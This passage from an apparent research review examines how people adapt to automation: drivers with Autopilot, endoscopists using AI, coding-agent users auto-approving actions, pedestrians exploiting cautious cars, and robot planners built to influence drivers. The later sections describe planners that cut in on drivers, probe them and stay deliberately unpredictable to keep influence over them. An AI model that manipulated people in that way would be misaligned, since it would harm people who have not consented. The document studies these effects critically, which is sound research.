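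An engineer who used such monitoring to check the takeover assumption, and looked only at escalated warnings, would conclude that supervision had improved a great deal, even though the initial reminders suggest it had worsened. The sensor also produced many false alarms, since drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the initial reminders. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

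The study has no comparison group, and the participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the reminders, so the results do not show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. Short lapses may also be safer than long ones, even if they happen more often.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The takeover assumption also applies outside cars. A hospital may assume that its doctors can work as well as before when an AI tool is switched off or misses something. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested part of this assumption at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The AI was on for some days and off for others, so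 the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

Working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made them less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, inattention may explain the drop better than lost skill, because three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades.

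The study was observational, though, and patients were not randomised between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but classed age only as under or over 60. Two centres had unusually high detection rates at the start, which may simply have fallen back towards the average.

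The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is below the original unaided rate, even though earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. The doctors may have become less careful even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

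Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that in a much larger American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose at facilities equipped with AI, whatever the endoscopist's skill. That study addressed a different question, and doctors could detect more with the AI available and still do worse when it is off.

If the Polish result is right, it also affects how to interpret trials of AI. Within the second period, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but this was no gain over the doctors' original performance. A trial can overstate the benefit of AI if its control group consists of people who use AI on other days, because that use may already have changed how they work.

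### Do users of AI assistants check less over time?

Coding agents are AI systems that write, edit and run software for a user, and they leave detailed records of how people supervise them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes such records from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Users can approve each action themselves or have all actions approved automatically. New users chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

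Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped approving every step and instead watched the work, intervening when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise a mostly reliable agent, but like Level 2 driving, it depends on people noticing problems without being alerted. The records do not show how many errors users missed. People who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions probably also have different skills and give it different tasks than people who try it a few times.

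A team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. These self-reports were collected only once, so they cannot show that anyone's checking declined.

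Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) examines whether people who use AI learn what they need to know to check its work. In a randomised experiment, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The experiment covered one short task, but it suggests that people who delegate to an AI while learning may later be worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

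### Under-trust

Experience can also lead people to rely on a machine less. In the Volvo trial, the odds that drivers were using either form of automation were 10% lower in the second half of the month. Group B's use of Pilot Assist fell from 2.4 hours to 0.6. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried the system cautiously and decided against it. It is hard to say whether this was disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because nobody has established that Pilot Assist would have made these drivers safer.

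Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate alarm can produce many if the danger is rare. Suppose a hazard arises in one hour out of 1,000. An alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 1% of the safe hours. In 10,000 hours it gives about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. People who learn this from experience may respond slowly or switch the alarm off. A proof that assumes a prompt response to every warning would then fail, even though these people are right that most of the alarms are false.

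### Training and monitoring that helped

Long runs without failure encourage people to stop checking automation, so one remedy is to let them experience failures safely. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), people operated a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Parasuraman and Riley describe another remedy that worked in the laboratory, where people monitored the automation better after briefly taking the task back from it.

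Training may also have affected how distracted drivers were in the Volvo trial. The training for groups A and B emphasised the limits of Pilot Assist, while group C's emphasised its benefits. Group C was by far the most distracted in the first two weeks. The warnings may have made new users in groups A and B more careful, but the other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

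Monitoring had some success with the Tesla drivers. The car locked drivers out of Autopilot 16 times, including 9 times in the first week and once in the fourth. One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts and responded faster as the month went on. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating warnings change behaviour, and suggest that earlier and faster escalation might shorten the periods in which drivers can safely ignore the system. Drivers may also accept stricter monitoring. In an IIHS survey reported by Fleet Management Weekly, most respondents thought lockouts would make them feel safer once someone had explained their purpose.

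Steering design may also affect vigilance. Some cars let the driver make small corrections without switching the automation off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. This was a survey of intentions, and the two groups of owners may differ in other ways.

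None of these measures gives engineers a probability of a missed takeover to use in a proof. A reliable machine fails too rarely for them to estimate it quickly from real failures. Engineers could instead stage harmless failures for people who have used the machine for months and count how many those people miss. The staged failures would have to be rare and hard to tell from real ones, because frequent ones would make people more vigilant than they are in ordinary use.

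## People who take advantage of a cautious machine

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers adapt to automated cars too, although they didn't choose to use the cars and weren't trained to deal with them. If they notice that a car always gives way, they can save time by forcing it to. They aren't necessarily over-trusting the car, because a pedestrian who expects it to stop is usually right. But they have one less reason to keep their distance, and a safety proof may have relied on that distance.

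### The crossing game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that pedestrians and cars play a similar game at crossings. Today pedestrians nearly always give way, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that obeys the law and avoids risk removes that doubt, so a pedestrian can win by stepping into the street. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

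Some simple algebra shows how sharp the change could be. Suppose a person gains b by stepping out if the car yields and loses c if it does not, and let p be the probability that it yields. Waiting gains nothing. Stepping out pays when

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c / (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.999. The person does better to wait if drivers fail to yield once in 100 times, and waiting is still better if drivers become five times as reliable and fail once in 500. But the person does better to step out in front of a car that fails only once in 10,000 times.

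A whole town would change more gradually, because people value their time and safety differently. The threshold falls to 0.995 for someone in a hurry whose b is 5, and it is 0.999999 for someone who sets c at a million. People also act on their own estimate of p, which may be too high or too low.

Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough room to brake, which is 15 m in the earlier street example. A well-informed pedestrian would step out 16 m ahead of the car but never 8 m ahead. That would annoy the passengers and slow the traffic, but the environment assumption would still hold.

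The danger is that people misjudge distances. Suppose they aim to step out 25 m ahead of the car, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 m. About one in 2,300 will step out closer than 15 m. If they learn to aim for 20 m, about one in 21 will. Their intended distance is only a fifth shorter and still safe, but they violate the assumption about 100 times as often.

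Millard-Ball's argument rests on a model. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes how he first modelled a pedestrian facing a human driver, and the pedestrian yielded. When he replaced the driver with a self-driving car in the model, the pedestrian crossed. He had not yet tried it on a real car. Later papers sometimes cite the result as if he had watched people cross in front of self-driving cars, so it can look better supported than it is.

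### How caution and exploitation feed each other

People can learn to exploit a cautious car without working out the probability that it will yield. Somebody steps out a little early, perhaps by accident, and the car stops. The person has saved a few seconds and nothing bad has happened, so they are more likely to do it again. This habit would usually form long before the person had strong evidence that the car reliably yields. To be 95% confident that it fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, they would need to see it yield about 3,000 times in a row.

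The habit may also carry over to cars that stop less reliably. A cyclist who has learned to ride through junctions without slowing may do so in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone.

A worst-case proof tends to produce a cautious car to begin with, and engineers can keep the loop going by making the car more cautious each time people adapt. If people start stepping out 12 m ahead, the engineers can restore the guarantee by slowing the car until it can stop within 12 m. In the street example, that means driving at 8.7 m/s instead of 10. If people then learn to step out at 9 m, the car has to slow to 7.3 m/s, and at 6 m to 5.6 m/s. Each revision makes the human model accurate again and gives people a new margin to use up. A slower car would also hurt people less if it hit them, which lowers c and makes stepping out more attractive.

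Robotics researchers call the end result of this process the freezing robot problem. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, explain that current automated cars typically have a low-level safety system that stops them when a sensor detects an obstruction close ahead. If every pedestrian in a busy area took full advantage of this, the car would make no progress. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may do so once they understand how the cars behave.

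### A simulation of cyclists who learn

In *The perils of perfect performance*, Thompson, Read and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when cyclists apply habits learned around one kind of car to another kind. Their simulated town had 4,356 junctions without signals, 2,000 human-driven cars and 500 cyclists. They then added 500 automated cars that always yielded and never hit anyone.

Each cyclist learned by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning. The rule describes how strongly a cyclist expects to meet an automated car. After a step in which the cyclist meets at least one, the expectation V changes by

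ΔV = k × (λ − V)

where λ is the highest value V can reach and k sets the speed of learning. With λ = 1 and k = 0.2, for example, V rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, and reaches about 0.89 after ten such steps. If the cyclist meets no automated cars for long enough, λ becomes 0 and the expectation fades. The higher V is, the less likely the cyclist is to slow down at a junction. The human drivers learned too, and they became more careful as they met more cyclists.

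Conflicts between cyclists and human-driven cars, which the researchers used as a stand-in for crashes, rose 2.6%, from 54.73 to 56.13 per time step. The automated cars caused none of these conflicts directly, but cyclists had learned from them to expect cars to yield, and some then failed to give way to human drivers. When the researchers added 500 human-driven cars instead, conflicts rose 15%, from 54.51 to 62.94.

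So the automated cars were still much safer than the same number of extra human drivers. If the cars would have added no conflicts without the cyclists' learning, they should have avoided 8.4 conflicts, and adaptation caused about 1.4 of those to happen anyway. By the measure used for risk compensation, that is an offset of about 17%.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human-driven cars with automated ones, one at a time. Until about half had been replaced, conflicts fell more slowly than the number of human drivers, because each remaining driver became more likely to have a conflict. Later, conflicts fell faster. Cyclists who no longer stopped for automated cars moved faster and met the remaining drivers more often, and those drivers learned to watch for them. Thompson and colleagues are unsure whether this would happen on real roads.

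The simulation shows that flawless cars can cause crashes they are not involved in. It is not evidence that cyclists learn to stop yielding or sometimes confuse the two kinds of car, because the researchers assumed both. The size of the effect depends on settings such as how long people remember. The model does not represent realistic speeds or traffic volumes, and it leaves out any change in how human drivers treat automated cars.

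### Do drivers accept smaller gaps?

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 2022) tested that last kind of change on a quiet road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men drove their own cars and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. The same professional driver drove the Prius every time, as consistently as possible. In some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the wheel low to make his hands less visible.

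As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, each participant waited beside the road and lowered a hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when the Prius looked automated (p = 0.001). Before their last three runs with the "automated" car, about half read a message praising its safety, and the others read a warning that it could miss things. The average gap fell from 8.82 s to 7.59 s among those who read the praise. The warning had no significant effect.

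The participants also overtook the Prius, and those who had read the praise moved back in 1.3 s ahead of it, compared with 1.7 s in runs before anyone had read a message. But when they followed the Prius, its appearance made no significant difference to the distance they kept. Soni and colleagues suggest that people leave smaller gaps in front of an automated car because the car behind then has to keep the distance. However, the satellite positioning was accurate only to about 4 m, so they could have missed a small change in following distance.

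Because the Prius drove the same way throughout, the participants were reacting to its appearance and reputation. A company's safety publicity might therefore change the behaviour that its safety proof assumes. Still, the gaps in this test were not dangerous in themselves. At 40 km/h, a gap of 7.59 s is 84 m, and the car in the street example could stop from that speed in about 18 m. The shorter distance after overtaking is more worrying.

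The participants only indicated when they would pull out, and they might have been more careful if they had actually been driving. Most were experienced drivers with a background in science or technology, and the researchers had told them how to recognise the automated car. Some said they felt safe because a person was sitting in it. Ten runs in one session cannot show whether the effect grows or fades over months.

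*Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator experiment with a different result. Participants turned left through oncoming traffic at 100 junctions. About 15% of the other cars were yellow and had no visible driver. Participants had been led to believe beforehand that these cars were automated, drove defensively and braked faster than people, but all the cars behaved alike. Participants earned an extra euro for each block of ten junctions they completed in time.

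Among the 12 drivers analysed, the gap accepted half the time was 3.09 s in front of automated cars and 3.08 s in front of human-driven ones. Yet seven of the 12 said they preferred to turn in front of automated cars. They may have chosen those cars without accepting smaller gaps, or been wrong about their own behaviour. The traffic contained few gaps between 3 and 6 s, which made a difference harder to detect. Unni and colleagues could also predict from brain activity, with 67% accuracy, which kind of car a driver was turning in front of. They interpret this as a difference in how people value the two decisions, but the automated cars also looked different.

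An earlier simulator study with 17 participants, published in 2019 by some of the same researchers, did find that drivers under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car. Conflicting results are not surprising with samples this small, and they leave the average effect uncertain.

An average may also hide opposite reactions. Soni and colleagues describe a Chinese field test with ten drivers. Those who trusted automated cars followed them more closely, sceptics kept further back, and neutral drivers treated them like any other car. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed how they drove, but in different ways.

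Some aggression towards automated cars may come from unease rather than an attempt to exploit them. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports questionnaire answers from 36 drivers in an online experiment. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to behave aggressively towards automated cars than towards human-driven ones, but they also felt more anxious and less comfortable around automated cars. Some may have wanted to get away from an unfamiliar car. A human model that represents people only as players in the crossing game would leave out this motive.

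### What robotaxi crash rates show

People in many cities now meet driverless cars every day. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same parent as Google, was sending more cars to a growing list of 15 US cities by August 2026. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* reports the company's claims that its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer airbag-deployment crashes than human-driven cars.

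These are the company's own figures, but they have an advantage over any laboratory study because they cover real streets and so include whatever adaptation had occurred by the time of the count. If people had learned to step out in front of these cars so recklessly that the cars were no safer than human drivers, the figures should show it.

As with risk compensation, a large fall in crashes does not rule out a large change in people's behaviour. If the cars would have prevented 95% of serious crashes if people had not adapted, but actually prevent 90%, the new behaviour has doubled the share that remains, from 5% to 10%.

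The figures also leave out two effects of adaptation. When someone blocks a robotaxi or steps out in front of it and the car stops, there is usually no crash to count, even if the person was closer than the proof allows. And if a cyclist gets used to riding in front of robotaxis and then does the same to a human driver, the collision does not appear in the robotaxi company's record. Thompson and colleagues' simulation suggests that such cases could matter most while robotaxis and human-driven cars share the road.

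Even a collision with someone who steps out suddenly is not necessarily a sign of adaptation. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes a nine-year-old who ran into the street outside a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) braked hard but hit the child, who was not seriously injured. The car in the street example would need nearly 10 m to stop from that speed. Children ran into streets before robotaxis existed, and nothing in the account suggests that this child was counting on the car to stop.

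A more direct test would measure how far away a car is when people step out in front of it. Robotaxis have the sensors to do this, and a company could track how the distance changes in the months after its cars arrive in a neighbourhood, then compare the trend with streets the cars rarely use. A fall from 25 m to 20 m would show up in this data long before there were enough crashes to reveal it.

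### Ways to discourage exploitation

A car could discourage people from stepping out by yielding less predictably. In the crossing game with b = 1 and c = 1,000, it would have to drive on at least once in about every 1,000 times someone stepped out. In *The autonomous vehicle is coming*, Read and Thompson consider cars that occasionally run into people on purpose, and find it hard to see how this could be legally or morally acceptable. A company also could not just pretend that its cars sometimes drive on, because people would eventually learn that they always stop.

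Camara and Fox propose that cars may need to maintain a credible threat of hitting pedestrians or of imposing some smaller penalty on them. The smaller penalty is more promising. Something unpleasant but harmless, such as sounding the horn, would only have to outweigh the few seconds a pedestrian saves by not waiting. If it were three times as bad as waiting, it would deter people if it happened slightly more than a third of the time. But the car would also have to distinguish people who are exploiting it from those who are slow, confused or legally crossing. Pedestrians may also get used to the horn, while it may still bother people who live nearby.

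Engineers can also make the car more assertive, so that it edges forward or takes its turn, as human drivers often do, instead of waiting for everyone else. The proof must then assume that people will move out of the way, and that assumption can fail too. An assertive car must also recognise when others have good reason to hold it up. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a robotaxi that tried to pass two police cars while they were slowing motorway traffic to protect workers ahead. The article does not attribute this to more assertive programming, but the incident illustrates the kind of judgement such programming would need.

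One possible response Millard-Ball lists is for cities to put up fences, remove crossings and enforce jaywalking rules more strictly. Read and Thompson object that separating cars from people would be enormously expensive and make streets less pleasant. They add that cities could do this now, and that it would remove much of the need for self-driving technology. Enforcement is cheaper, but a fine deters people only if they expect to get caught. In the crossing game, a fine worth 50 times the time saved would not deter anyone who expected to pay it once in 100 crossings.

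Another proposal is to hide which cars are automated, since people cannot exploit a car they do not recognise. This could work while there are few such cars. Suppose that human drivers yield 99% of the time and automated cars 99.99%. If pedestrians cannot tell them apart, the average stays below the 0.999 threshold until about 91% of cars are automated. Beyond that point, stepping out in front of any car becomes worthwhile, including those whose human drivers fail to yield once in 100 times, so disguise would then endanger people. Disguise would also be difficult, because robotaxis carry visible sensors and have nobody in the driver's seat.

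Thompson and colleagues instead recommend making automated cars easy to recognise, so that cyclists do not expect the same behaviour from human drivers. Their reasoning is sensible, but their simulation gives it little support. When they varied how noticeable the automated cars were, conflicts barely changed, from 55.86 per step for the least noticeable to 56.15 for the most. In their equation, being noticeable mainly affects how fast cyclists learn, so the result is weak evidence about whether clear markings would help a cyclist choose correctly at a junction. Markings would also help anyone who wanted to exploit the cars.

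Finally, a city could accept the new behaviour and design for it. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could create more streets for pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edges of busy districts. Where cars and people still mix, the cars could drive slowly enough for the proof to cover people who step out close ahead. At 5 m/s, the car in the street example stops within 5 m. However, a 3 km trip that took five minutes at 10 m/s would take ten at 5 m/s, even if nobody stepped out.

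## Robots that plan to change what people do

When pedestrians learn to step out in front of a cautious car, their behaviour changes in a way its designers did not want. Engineers also build robots that change people's behaviour on purpose. For example, an automated car may nudge into the next lane because its planner, the software that chooses its actions, predicts that the driver there will brake and make room.

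Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, call a robot's new policy influential if it earns the robot a higher expected total reward than the old one and the person follows a different policy in response. The reward is a score that designers assign to outcomes such as making progress and avoiding collisions. A cautious car that pedestrians exploit does not meet this definition, because the change lowers its reward. The definition does not mention the person's interests, so it covers a car that gets a speeding driver to slow down as well as one that forces its way to the front of a queue. In principle, it also covers a machine that changes what people believe or want.

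### Planning around a predicted response

Most automated cars predict where other drivers are going and then keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a planner that predicts how the other driver would respond to each thing the car might do. Let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R a sequence of actions the robot could take, and u_H a sequence of actions by the human. R_R and R_H are their total rewards. The robot chooses

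u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where

u_H*(x, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

"Arg max" means the choice that makes the reward largest. The second optimisation is nested inside the first. The robot predicts the human's best response to each plan it considers, then picks the plan whose predicted response gives the robot the largest reward.

Suppose a self-driving car is planning to move into a lane where a human driver is approaching. It can wait and merge behind that driver, or edge in ahead. The rewards below are illustrative.

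| Car's plan | Driver's response | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | Keep speed | 4 | 10 |
| Merge behind | Slow down | 3 | 6 |
| Edge in | Keep speed | −200 | −200 |
| Edge in | Slow down | 10 | 6 |

If the car merges behind, the driver does best to keep their speed, and the car gets 4. If it edges in, the driver does best to slow down, and the car gets 10, so the car edges in. A planner that treated the driver as a moving obstacle would expect them to keep their speed whatever the car did, and would merge behind. Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast between their planner and one that treats people as obstacles.

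A real car chooses among continuous steering and acceleration commands, so it cannot list its options in a table. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the program calculates how a small change in the robot's path would alter the human's, and uses this to improve the plan step by step. The car carries out only the first action, then observes the road and plans again. The human's reward function is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the edge of the road. Inverse reinforcement learning chooses the weights that make recorded human driving as probable as possible.

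The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. A user study suggested that the car could change real people's behaviour as planned. Sagheb and colleagues class this work as short-term influence because it does not account for how people's responses change as they get to know the car.

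### How efficient planning becomes aggressive

When the car edges in, the driver loses 4 points in the table, but the car's objective doesn't include that loss. The planner uses the driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do. The more a driver wants to avoid a crash, the more confidently the car can cut in front of them. In the planner that Sagheb and colleagues tested, the car lost 10 points for a collision, while the human was modeled as losing 100.

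*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) observes that a selfish objective did little harm in earlier cars, which planned as if they could not affect other people's plans and so stayed out of the way. With a better model of people, the same kind of objective leads cars to cut people off and inch forward at intersections.

Their remedy is to add a penalty for inconvenience. Working with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, they give the car the total cost

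C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the human's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the human's cost in a reference case. The weight λ sets how much the human's inconvenience counts in the car's planning. In the merging example, the driver scores 10 if left undisturbed and 6 if the car edges in, so the inconvenience is 4. Edging in is worth 10 − 4λ to the car and merging behind is still worth 4, so the car merges behind once λ exceeds 1.5.

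The result also depends on the reference case. Sun and colleagues consider a road without the car, a car that does everything it can to help the human, and a car that carries on as it was. Suppose a human is waiting to turn right and an automated car approaches from the left. On an empty road, or with a helpful car, the human could have turned immediately, so the courteous car slows down. If the car had kept its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the car causes no inconvenience by going first, compared with that case.

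In simulation, a selfish car cut in with a small gap and made the human brake. As λ increased, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep the same speed. When the human started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. Adding courtesy to the model made its predictions significantly closer to recorded human driving, which suggests that people drive with some courtesy.

Courteous planning would make a car less aggressive, but it relies on the same human model. If that model wrongly represents braking as a minor inconvenience to the driver, the car will still cut in.

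### Probing a driver to learn how they respond

The nested optimisation assumes that the robot knows the human's reward function. A function fitted to many drivers may describe a particular driver poorly, and the same driver can be attentive one day and distracted the next. The car can revise its estimate as it watches, but some facts about a driver affect behaviour only in certain situations. For example, a driver stuck behind an automated car at 20 m/s may behave the same way whether they are content with that speed or want to go faster.

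*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a car that experiments to learn a human driver's desired speed. The car assigns a probability to each of 30 possible speeds. After each human action, it raises the probability of the speeds that make that action likely. It alternates between five seconds of taking the actions it expects to change these probabilities most and five seconds of only observing.

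In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the driver wanted to travel at 25 m/s. After 50 seconds, the probing car's most likely estimate of that speed was 23.56 m/s, while a car that only observed settled on 19.86 m/s, close to its own speed. The difference would affect what the car did next. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the estimate is above 23 m/s, the car should slow down and block the driver to get them to change lanes. The simulated driver followed a standard formula with fixed settings, so the test provides little evidence about drivers whose style changes, perhaps because the probing annoys them.

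Sadigh's version rewards the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver as well as for reaching its goal. The car nudges into the next lane, then completes the merge if the driver is attentive or retreats if the driver is distracted. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that such probing estimated driving style and attention significantly better than passive observation. A drawback is that the car detects a distracted driver by moving towards them while they are not looking.

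### Drivers who stop yielding

The method also assumes that the human can anticipate the robot's plan. In the formula, the driver responds to the whole sequence u_R, although a real driver has seen only the beginning of it. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, defend this as a reasonable approximation because the car replans repeatedly. The formula also assumes that the driver never tries to influence the car. Sadigh simplified the model this way partly because the full two-sided game is too hard to solve and partly because people do not usually behave as game theory predicts in everyday tasks.

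Finally, the modeled driver reacts to a given plan in the same way on the fiftieth encounter as on the first. Sagheb and colleagues tested what happens when real people meet such a planner repeatedly. Participants shared a simulated road with an automated car that gained points by slowing them down. They met it 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

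The car's influence faded over repeated encounters. On average across the three settings, online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where people had rarely yielded even at the start. The in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings.

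Participants in the in-person study had practised without automated cars until they consistently scored at expert level, so the change was probably not just better driving. But the study had no comparison with a car that did not try to influence them, and some may simply have learned to drive around another vehicle. They also earned points for making progress and could not get hurt, so people on a real road might take longer to test whether the car would back down.

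The merging example suggests why drivers may learn not to yield to the car. The planner predicts that the driver will slow down because keeping their speed would end in a crash worth −200 points. But the car replans as it goes, so if the driver keeps coming, the car will usually back off and the driver will get close to 10 points instead of 6. Once people know this, keeping their speed is their best response, but the planner still predicts that they will yield.

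The results of another experiment by Sagheb and colleagues fit this explanation. Eleven people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that used the same kind of planner and always backed away when they came within a certain distance. As participants got used to the drone, they insisted on going first more often. The drone spent more time reversing in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

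### Planning for people who adapt

Sagheb and colleagues' own framework includes the adaptation in the human model. The robot keeps track of three things:

- s, the physical state, such as the positions and speeds of the cars;
- z, the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively;
- φ, the rules by which the person changes strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges in front of me".

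The robot's actions affect all three. A single merge may make a driver more defensive, which changes z. After many merges, the driver may decide to accelerate whenever the car approaches, which changes φ. Earlier methods either leave φ out or hold it constant.

The robot can observe s, but it has to infer z and φ. It starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these after every action by the person. It then chooses actions for their expected total reward over the whole series of encounters, taking into account how its actions will affect the person's later behaviour. This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process. Exact solutions are usually too hard to compute, so the program approximates one.

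In a simulation of 100 encounters, the driver normally responded to the car but became assertive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six. After a crash, the driver became defensive again. The new planner slowed this driver more than the earlier planner did and had fewer collisions. It had a considerable advantage because its φ represented exactly the two roles the driver switched between.

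In the main test with real people, 20 participants each completed 180 trials in a driving simulator. They encountered the earlier planner, the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the new planner, each 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new planner held drivers back significantly more than the other two in both settings (p < 0.001). It also caused fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy planner on the highway.

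These results are promising for the method but somewhat less certain than the p-values indicate. The tests appear to treat 600 trials per planner in each setting as separate observations, although only 20 people produced them. The tests also compare the planners' overall performance without directly testing whether the new planner's influence declined. Thirty encounters in one experiment are also far fewer than a commuter might have with a fleet of automated cars in a year.

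Participants found the new planner harder to predict than the other two. The drone was made deliberately unpredictable by a simplified version of the framework, which gave it extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its objective. It therefore switched at random between yielding early and yielding late, and it spent significantly less time reversing than the predictable drone. Preventing people from learning what a robot will do may be an effective way to keep influence over them, but they would normally need to know this to stay safe around it.

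The framework also assumes a fixed human model, but one that describes how people's responses change rather than how they respond. The planner will still mispredict a driver who adapts in a way that the designers did not include.

### Reasons to influence people, and objections

A car on a busy road can hardly avoid affecting other drivers. If it always waits for a large gap, it holds up the queue behind it. Two cars can also get stuck at an intersection, each waiting for the other, and one can resolve this by reversing slightly, with little inconvenience to anyone. People may prefer a car that takes part in this give and take. In a virtual reality experiment, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that drivers had better experiences with a car that responded to their behaviour than with cars that always or never yielded.

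Influence could also benefit traffic as a whole. Lazar and colleagues propose that automated cars get human drivers to change lanes or open gaps so that the automated cars can travel together in close groups. Suppose cars are 5 m long and stay 30 m behind the vehicle ahead, except that automated cars follow each other at 5 m. If half the cars are automated and the order is random, each car takes up 28.75 m of road on average. If all the automated cars travel together, the average falls to 22.5 m, so the lane holds 28% more cars. But much of this gain may be available without reordering cars within each lane. Lazar and colleagues' bound implies that on a three-lane road, once cars are divided between lanes in the best way, reordering them adds at most 20% to capacity. A city could achieve much of that division by dedicating a lane to automated cars.

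Slowing a dangerous driver is a more appealing use, and it is Sagheb and colleagues' running example. But the reward in their experiments rose whenever the human slowed down, whether or not the human had been speeding. A car built to prevent speeding should not be rewarded for slowing someone who is already driving at a safe speed.

The people these cars influence have not consented. It would be odd to require consent for every nudge, since human drivers edge in front of each other without asking. But a company can apply one tactic to thousands of people a day and refine it with data from each encounter. Drivers have particular reason to object if the tactic depends on hiding the car's objective from them.

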